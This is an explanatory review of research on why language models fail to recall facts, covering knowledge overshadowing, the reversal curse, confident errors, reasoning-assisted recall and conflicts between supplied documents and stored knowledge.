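Kang and Choi also tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together. The models memorised these facts but did not get better at recalling other rare ones. This is consistent with *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, which found that models tend to learn word statistics instead of facts. It also suggests that a model can't just learn to ignore co-occurrence in general, since it still needs to have stored the right answer.

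### When a common association suppresses a rarer one

A model may have learned the right answer and still give one that belongs to a similar, more common statement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. It occurs when a prompt contains two conditions, $A$ and $B$, but the model's answer $y$ depends almost entirely on $A$:

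$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

A model asked for a female researcher in deep learning may name Yoshua Bengio, who is a man, because "deep learning" has overshadowed "female". If "Obama" similarly overshadows "born", the model will give a city associated with Obama, regardless of what the user asks about him.

Examples from real models are hard to interpret. The open model OLMo named Bengio and Yann LeCun when asked for outstanding female AI scientists. Researchers found 431 mentions of male AI scientists in its training text and none of female ones. The model may therefore have had few women to name, so the error could come from missing knowledge as much as from overshadowing.

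To control what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on invented facts. In one task, they assigned random future years to invented events, such as a psychologist's groundbreaking research in 2028. The training sets contained only statements the model was supposed to learn, but one type of statement was 10 to 100 times as common as a similar, rarer type. The researchers then measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rarer question ($\mathrm{HR}$, the hallucination rate) and divided this by how often it gave that answer to the question where it belongs ($\mathrm{RR}$, the recall rate):

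$$R = \frac{\mathrm{HR}}{\mathrm{RR}}$$

If a model recalls the common answer correctly 90% of the time and wrongly gives it as the answer to the rarer question 45% of the time, $R$ is 50%. The table gives $R$ for Llama-2-7B.

| What the questions test | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Place of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
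| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Negation ("who is not ...") | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The rate rises with the imbalance in every task. These experiments are stronger evidence than Kang and Choi's counts that the imbalance causes the errors, because the researchers set the imbalance themselves and no false statement in the training data could explain the errors.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, went on to propose a formula for the effect. They trained models on sequences of random tokens and varied three quantities: the relative popularity $P$, the relative length $L$ and the size of the model $S$. $P$ is the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones. $L$ compares the length of the whole prompt with the part that distinguishes it from the common statement. In "Barack Obama was born in the city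 of", only "born" separates the question from others about Obama and a city, so $L$ would be 8 if every word were one token. They report that $R$ rises with the logarithm of each quantity:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ come from fitting the formula to the results. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in popularity adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate. Longer prompts and larger models would also make overshadowing worse.

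The 2024 results on event times allow a rough check of the formula. A line of this form through Llama-2-7B's figures at 10:1 and 100:1 predicts 55.6% at 25:1 and 63.0% at 50:1, about 4 to 5 points above the actual rates. Zhang and colleagues used the fit from random tokens to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, and report an average relative error of 8.0%. So the formula is a reasonable approximation within the range they tested. It can't hold everywhere, because it would eventually predict rates below zero or above 100%.

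The claim about model size has weaker support. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Zhang and colleagues tested five sizes of Pythia. The average rate was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for the largest. But at an imbalance of 100:1, the smallest had the higher rate, 95.8% against 92.7% for the largest. The formula is difficult to apply to a commercial model because nobody outside the company can count the relevant statements in its training text.

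Zhang and colleagues also used the idea to correct errors without retraining the model. Their method, CoDA, removes a word from the prompt and compares the new predictions with the original ones. If the predictions barely change, the model may have ignored that word. CoDA then scores each plausible answer by how much the word raises its probability:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

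Here $X$ is the full prompt and $X'$ is the prompt without the word. Suppose a model asked where Obama was born gives Chicago a probability of 0.5 and Honolulu 0.3. Without "born", the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05. Including the word slightly lowers the probability of Chicago but makes Honolulu six times as likely, so CoDA chooses Honolulu. The method works only if the correct answer is still among the model's plausible predictions.

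CoDA raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% on a test about the times of events. This supports the idea that models sometimes have enough information to answer correctly when they give an overshadowed answer. However, Zhang and colleagues did not study the model's internal states, so the result does not show that the corrected errors were associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' sense.

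The two explanations are compatible. Co-occurrence can explain why "Obama" strongly favours "Chicago", and overshadowing can explain why "born" fails to correct this. Both fit Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of recall. To link these explanations directly to associated errors, an experimenter could check whether the wrong fathers and spouses in Cheang and colleagues' data appear unusually often with the subject in the training text.

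### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

Cheang and colleagues did not test whether a model that made an associated error could also produce the correct answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* starts with questions that a model reliably answers correctly and repeats them in two settings. In one, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, Bob answers questions from Alice, the smarter student, in a test that he only needs to pass.

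The researchers counted a wrong answer as confident if the model's certainty was above a threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled answers. In the main experiments, between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as confident.

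When a model plays Bob, its wrong answers might come from the prompt's description of a weaker student rather than a failure to recall the fact. The child's request is a fairer test because it doesn't imply that the answers should be poor. With that prompt, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% were above 0.9.

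The confident errors were also more consistent across prompts than chance would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that led to a confident error under at least one of the two prompts did so under both. Random samples of the model's errors overlapped by about 4%. Some questions therefore seem especially likely to produce confident errors, though this doesn't show whether an association with a name is responsible.

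Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed many of these errors. This is partly true by definition, because a filter that lets through every answer above a certainty threshold can't catch errors above it. But three different measures of certainty all left a substantial share of errors undetected. Simhi and colleagues likewise report in *HACK* that some methods that perform well on average fail disproportionately on confident errors about known facts.

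A confident error about a known fact may also be an associated error, meaning one that depends strongly on the subject, whether or not the model can recall the right answer. But it may instead depend on the style of the prompt or on something else.

### Do internal states reveal whether an answer is true?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. They present this as a challenge to earlier work, including *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025), which finds that those states contain information about whether answers are correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that models have factual knowledge that their answers do not reveal.

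Some of the disagreement may come from mixing different types of error. In Cheang and colleagues' data, 84% of LLaMA's errors are unassociated and fairly easy to detect. A detector that scored 0.93 on those and 0.69 on associated errors would score about 0.89 overall. It would appear to recognise false answers in general while being unreliable on the errors that most resemble correct recall. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports better detection than earlier methods in Gemma-2-9B, using features from a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a single classifier trained on all types of error, so its results could also hide weak detection of associated errors.

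A model could also give a wrong answer, with no sign that it is wrong, while having the right one stored. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B's most likely token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, while one of its five most likely tokens matched it 57.9% of the time.

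Those figures probably exaggerate how much the model has stored, because Tao and colleagues counted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer. If the answer were Portland, the first piece of "Portugal" could count as a match. Their results were more modest when they stopped models from answering "unsure", so that the models had to produce the answer themselves. On the most popular DBpedia entities, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for LLaMA3-70B.

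This kind of evidence does not contradict Cheang and colleagues. A model can contain information that favours Olympia without containing a reliable signal that Seattle is wrong. To detect the error, a probe needs a feature shared by wrong answers to many different questions, and associated errors may have very little in common.

The two views still conflict over whether internal states contain any information about truth when the model makes an associated error. The probe on LLaMA's last position scored 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so it found some difference between these errors and correct answers. That difference may have been a weak signal of truth, or it may have been the type of question, if dates of birth, for instance, made up more of the errors than of the correct answers. Cheang and colleagues tested only a few kinds of probe on two fairly small models, so a better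 probe might find more. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that a probe-based method handles confident errors about known facts better than existing methods, which also suggests that internal states contain information that the usual measures of certainty miss.

A fairer test would compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so that the subject, its popularity and the relation stay the same. The questions in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* allow this comparison because the model answers them correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. The experimenter would also have to prevent the probe from simply detecting which prompt was used, for example by training it with one wording and testing it with several others.

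## Contradictory answers about the same fact

A model can state a fact correctly and then get the same fact wrong when the question is reversed. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspect that the order of the names in the training text is responsible. They use the term "reversal curse" when a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer questions that give B and ask for A.

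### Learning a fact in one order

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences always put the name first for 30 of the facts and the description first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on these sentences, then asked it new questions in both orders.

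| Order in the training text | Correct, question in the same order | Correct, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. For the name-first facts, the researchers also found that, given the description, the correct name was not significantly more probable than a random one. This held in 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3, so the models had not even partly learned the reverse. Training on more facts, using a Llama model and adding examples in both orders did not help either. The problem is not a lack of logic, because a model can easily reverse the statement when it appears in the prompt.

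Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts for 33% of the pairs. The two percentages are of different totals, because the reversed questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied.

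This experiment is also weaker evidence about word order than the first. Most celebrities' parents are obscure, and models tend to do worse on questions about obscure names. Berglund and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4's training text, and they call their conclusions from this test tentative. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. Such training can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 models, which had none, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

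### Why the first name becomes the key

We would expect the reversal curse if a model stores a fact under whatever the text mentions first. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" adjusts the weights so that the model can predict the film from the vector at the end of "Daphne Barrington". It doesn't teach the model to predict the name from the film, because the name comes first. To answer a question that starts with the film, the model needs a second entry with the film as the key, which training has not created.

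Berglund and colleagues briefly offer a version of this explanation and cite supporting evidence from other research. Meng and colleagues' edits to stored facts also work in only one direction. Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's output, and found that examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than those in the reverse order.

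*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. Under its assumptions, training on one direction alone leaves the weights that would hold the reverse links at exactly zero, so the correct answer to a reversed question scores no higher than any other candidate. This matches the GPT-3 result. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes from tests that models do understand that one relation is the inverse of another, and that training on both orders makes accuracy nearly equal in both directions.

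A description can also serve as the key. GPT-3 did best when the training text gave the description first and the question asked for the name. The order of the text seems to determine what the model can use to look up the fact, and names often serve as keys because many sentences about people begin with them.

Many facts about popular subjects appear on the web in both orders, which hides the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare. They trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse, keeping names intact, and report far better results on reversed questions. The training objective also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored zero.

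A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learn by filling in hidden words and found that they could answer reversed questions only if training had required them to predict the entity being asked for. Measurements of the models' internal vectors fit two separate entries better than one shared record. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses that find reversal failures even in models that can use the words on both sides of a gap.

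### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A wrong answer to a reversed question could mean that the model never stored the fact or that it can't retrieve what it stored. Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile to separate these cases. One fact in it is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two questions test whether the model stored this fact by supplying the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name. Four open questions omit the passage. Two of them give the band and ask for the bassist, and the other two do the reverse. Each of these four also has a multiple-choice version.

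A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of the questions with the passage, and as known only if it succeeds on all four open questions. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without extended reasoning, in which the model generates intermediate text before it answers. The figures below are for six of the models, as percentages of all facts.

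| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded and known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

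The paper puts the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode but do not recall without reasoning at 25–33% in the introduction and 26–34% in the results. The last two columns add up to 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5, so the second range is correct. Calderon and colleagues also use it in their August 2026 summary.

The size of this gap depends partly on the stricter standard for knowing a fact. Without reasoning, GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of the facts it encodes. But it answers both direct questions (which follow the order of the Wikipedia text) for 82.9% of the encoded facts. A test that used only direct questions would therefore give a failure rate of about 17%, which is still high for facts the model can produce when it is shown the passage.

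Models fail to recall rare facts more often than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-read fifth. It recalls 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. The earlier frequency studies took low accuracy on rare facts to mean that models never learned them. That still seems right for the smallest models, which fail to encode most of the facts, but it looks wrong for the strongest models on many of the facts in Wikipedia. WikiProfile can't show whether the strongest models also encode facts that appear only in more obscure sources.

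Twelve of the 13 models also do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 recalls 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. The gap is much smaller than in Berglund and colleagues' experiments, presumably because many of these facts appear in both orders in the training text of current models.

### Recognising the answer in multiple choice

In multiple choice, reverse questions are no longer harder than direct ones. They are easier for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. They argue that a model that can pick out Love and Money as the band Bobby Paterson helped to form must have stored the link from Paterson to the band.

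But a model could answer this question with only the link from the band to Paterson. The options name four bands, so the model can look up each one and check which leads to Paterson. An open question names no bands to look up. Or the model may only recognise that "Bobby Paterson" and "Love and Money" often appear together.

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) controlled the order in which the models saw each fact, which makes their experiment a good test. They fine-tuned chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then asked open and multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. Open answers are scored by how many words of the correct answer they contain, and guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

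| Training text | Question gives | Open answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The name-first results are similar to WikiProfile's. Reverse questions are almost impossible when open-ended but slightly easier than direct ones when multiple-choice. These models had seen each fact in only one order, so a model can answer reverse multiple-choice questions without training text that states the fact in reverse. A forward lookup from each option would explain this.

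The description-first results support this explanation. The model could name the right person when asked an open question, yet it did little better than chance when that name was one of four options. Lin and colleagues suggest that models start from any names they see. Starting from the names doesn't help here, because the model learned to recall the name from the description but not the description from the name.

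To check this, they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Across four models, 70% to 100% of the recalled facts began with a name, even when the question gave only a description. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Asked to pick the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. What a model writes may not match its internal computation, but the pattern is consistent with the models' multiple-choice scores. The result is also some of the clearest behavioural evidence that the lookup starts from a name, since adding the correct name to the question made the answer worse.

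WikiProfile's multiple-choice results therefore show that the models have stored something about the fact, but not that they have stored a link in each direction. Calderon and colleagues are right to call the reversal curse a recall problem if a fact counts as stored whenever some question can elicit it. But if storing this fact requires an entry for Bobby Paterson that leads to the band, the models may not have stored it.

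### What the passage adds to the encoding test

The encoding test has a similar limitation. The model reads an average of 116 words from the Wikipedia page and must always name the entity that comes later in the text. Calderon and colleagues did not write a version for reverse questions, because the passage often contains the answer. So when a model encodes a fact but fails the reverse questions, the test does not show that the model ever stored the reverse link.

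The passage might help the model recall a sentence it has memorised word for word. It may also let the model infer the answer or narrow the choice. The Love and Money passage, for example, names the other three members, so the model can rule them out.

Guessing from the passage is unlikely to explain most of the results. The pipeline rejected answers that seemed easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B, given the same passages, encoded only 14.3% of the facts. But larger models are better at guessing. A useful control would give them similar passages about events after their training ended, which they could complete correctly only by inference.

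### How extended reasoning helps recall

Among models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of the facts they encode but do not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they do not encode. Reasoning helps most where recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it adds 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduces the gap between direct and reverse questions from about 9 points to 2.

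These questions don't need several steps of logic, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. It may make answers more varied, which gives the model more chances to hit on the right one. But Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason also became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only when prompted to, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time. Training in reasoning may therefore matter, although the model families also differ in other ways.

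Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism in models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They first measured how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers was correct. If each attempt has probability $p$ of success, this is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance per attempt would find the answer within 100 attempts about 63% of the time. With up to 100 attempts, reasoning still gave a clear advantage, and in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions answered. Reasoning therefore makes likely answers more likely and also brings out answers that the model would almost never produce without it.

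Part of the benefit comes from generating more tokens. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. Using the sentence only once helped less. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later positions can use the results. But on SimpleQA Verified, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

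The content of the reasoning accounts for much of the rest. The researchers extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off. It did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but succeeded when given its own list of the first nine. Continuing a familiar sequence may have helped in this case, but the effect also held on average across both sets of questions.

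Reasoning might also help with reversed questions in another way. Gekhman and colleagues observed that models often list candidate answers as they reason. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed could list Scottish bands of the period and look up the members of each. This would turn an open question into something like a multiple-choice one, and it would work even if the model had no link from Paterson to the band. No one appears to have tested whether this explains the smaller direction gap.

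Recalling false facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of Gemini's answers were correct when every fact in its reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions may lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts still did worse, but the difference appears smaller. The researchers did not insert false facts to test their effect, so this comparison does not prove that false facts caused the wrong answers.

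Reasoning also takes time and computation. In the leading models, 10% to 20% of WikiProfile's facts are accessible only with reasoning, but to use it selectively, a model would need to recognise when its direct answer is unreliable, which is difficult when a wrong answer has high probability. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that keeping only reasoning with true facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, but checking those facts required a web search. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can improve this.

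### Rewording and translation

Rewording a question can change the answer, just as changing the spelling of a name can. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues studied this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), which Berglund and colleagues list among earlier findings of inconsistency. By contrast, Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more conversational versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, after correcting for the number of tests.

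The two findings need not conflict, because the tests in WikiProfile compare overall success rates. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly in each of two wordings. The same 700 might be correct both times. Or 100 answers might change from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right, so the model contradicts itself on 200 facts with the same success rate. Comparing success rates can't distinguish these cases.

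The questions and models differ too. Earlier tests often used sentences with a missing word, where the template can suggest an answer, as Cao and colleagues found with BERT. WikiProfile uses complete questions, and its pipeline removed those that seemed ambiguous. Each direction has only two wordings, and they clearly mean the same thing. The newer models may also be less sensitive to wording. The result is good evidence that neither style of question is harder on average, but it doesn't show that a model gives the same answer to every rewording.

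Translating a question changes the form of the name as well as the rest of the wording. The neuron that responds to Paris in several scripts suggests that a model can recognise the same entity in different languages, at least for a very famous city. It may still fail to retrieve the same fact about that entity, particularly if the training text stated the fact in only one language. The link between languages may also work better in one direction than the other, since Grosse and colleagues saw the same effect of order in translation. A direct test would use WikiProfile's English passages and ask its open questions in other languages. If a model encoded a fact in English but could not answer in Polish, the failure would resemble the one for reverse questions.

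### Producing an answer and checking one

A model may fail to produce an answer but accept it when a user suggests it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked both abilities while teaching 150 invented facts to eight open models. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contained only statements of the facts. The researchers then asked the models to name the cure, confirm the correct one and reject a false one.

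The models learned to check answers before they could produce them. For a time, they could reliably tell the right cure from a wrong one but could almost never name it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. Some failures of recall in commercial models could have a similar cause, if later training weakens facts that a model learned early.

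Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Checking is easier to get right by guessing, since a guess is right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open one. If the model knew a fraction $k$ of the scores and guessed the rest, its average would be $k + (1-k)/2$, so 84% would correspond to $k = 68\%$, which is still more than the 50% it could produce. However, it may not have remembered the exact score in all of those cases, because knowing roughly how a game ended is enough to reject some false scores.

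More reasoning effort did not make GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 noticeably better at producing these answers, which seems to contradict WikiProfile. One reason may be that Davidson and colleagues compared levels of effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. Davidson and colleagues' questions are also less suited to reasoning, because stock prices, lottery numbers and scores have few related facts that could lead a model to the exact figure.

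Models can also contradict themselves when they check answers. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to some of the invented facts and continued training the models on the new versions. The models began to give the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to check the old and new answers separately, they accepted both. Nothing in the new training text stated that the old answer was false.

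Something similar happens with real facts that change often. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart, in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting songs that had held that place in a nearby week than at rejecting random songs from the top ten. They made this error most often when the song had held the place one week earlier or later.

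## When a supplied text contradicts what the model remembers

Many applications put a document in the prompt so that the model can use facts newer than its training. For example, Argentina's men's football team were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match may still name Argentina as champions, even with a report of Spain's win in the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use this example but add that the model should keep the answer it remembers if the document is false.

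### Replacing the answer in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited real passages to contradict what a model remembered. One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and its passage describes the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage. The model should then have answered Taiwan, but it still answered Germany.

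They mainly tested T5, a Google model, after training it to answer questions from passages. They used only questions that it answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer after the edit, and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. If it answers Germany 20% of the time, Taiwan 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

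When passages were edited to replace the original answer with a substitute, T5 still gave the original up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and up to 75% after training on questions about news articles. Even the version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. Flaws in the edited passages may explain some of the other answers, since people who read them picked out the substitute as the answer in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the original answers in unedited passages.

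Much of what T5 remembered came from its training on the questions. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in it. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can prefer a memorised answer to the supplied passage, but weaker evidence about facts learned from ordinary text. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio also rose with model size, from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

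To test the effect of popularity, Longpre and colleagues replaced people's names with those of more or less famous people. When T5 had seen the original answer in training, it gave the substitute more often if the substitute was famous. If the substitute was obscure, T5 more often gave the original answer or a different one altogether. Popularity mattered less for answers T5 had not seen in training.

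An edited passage also retains clues to the original answer. The date of the declaration of war still fits Germany even when the country's name has been changed. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that such clues explain why Xie and colleagues (2024) found far less resistance when they used fluent passages written to support the new answer. Models accepted that answer about 96% of the time.

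### Attention heads that favour one answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, examined models' internals to find the source of each answer. Their prompts make a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for Poland's capital. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make nearly 63,000 prompts, which they gave to Pythia and GPT-2 models.

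The models gave the remembered capital more often for countries that appear often in Pythia's training text. They were also less likely to accept a supplied city if that city appeared often in the training text, which is the reverse of what Longpre and colleagues found for famous people. One possible reason is that every supplied city is the capital of another country. A model trained on a lot of text about Beijing strongly associates Beijing with China, which may make it less likely to accept Beijing as the capital of Poland.

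Yu and colleagues then measured how much each attention head favours one city over the other:

$$d_i = (h_i W_i) \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of head $i$, $W_i$ is the set of weights that writes this output to the residual stream, and each $u$ is the vector the model uses to score a word. The result is positive if the head favours London, the supplied answer, and negative if it favours Warsaw.

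In Pythia-1.4b, they identified a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19. Without intervention, the model gave the supplied city for 26% of the prompts and the remembered capital for 43%. Multiplying the memory head's signal by −0.7 changed these figures to 86.2% and 4%. Strengthening the in-context head added only about 12 percentage points to the share of supplied answers. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%, perhaps because MLP layers contribute much of the remembered fact.

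The memory head is probably not a general switch between memory and text. The words it promotes most strongly are mostly geographical, and the same intervention failed on a wider set of facts, where it reduced both remembered and supplied answers. A factor of −0.7 also reverses the head's contribution rather than only removing it. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work by Li and colleagues (2025), who found that heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly.

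### What favours the text in newer models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and added five other relations, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often (the correlation with size was 0.53), partly because they know more. Even without a false claim in the prompt, the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not say who wrote any of the books, so when the text made a false claim, they had no remembered answer to conflict with it. On capitals and official languages, however, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the facts, so those results do reflect a conflict between memory and the text.

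Several of the earlier findings depend on the model. In 17 of the 31 models, remembered answers were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries, but the effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. These may have been trained on enough text to store even rare facts firmly, although the researchers estimated frequency from general word counts because Qwen3's training text is not public. Further training after the main training lowered the rate of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3.

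The form of the prompt mattered at least as much. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it. In Pythia-2.8b, a paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question raised acceptance from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, such a paragraph lowered acceptance by as much as 28 and 39 points respectively. Replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could change Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers by 95 points. (The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points.) A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on its memory.

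Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested commercial models with 450 PopQA questions. Each prompt put a one-sentence false answer before the question, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. He then showed each model its own earlier answer, said a new source disagreed, and asked again. Acceptance fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

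The second version involves more than the model's memory, because the model's first answer is now in the prompt too. The prompt therefore contains two conflicting statements, along with the announcement that they disagree. Popularity also began to matter. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer for 84.6% of the least popular subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular ones, and the other four models showed the same trend. For obscure subjects, the first answer may have been a guess, which a model is more likely to abandon.

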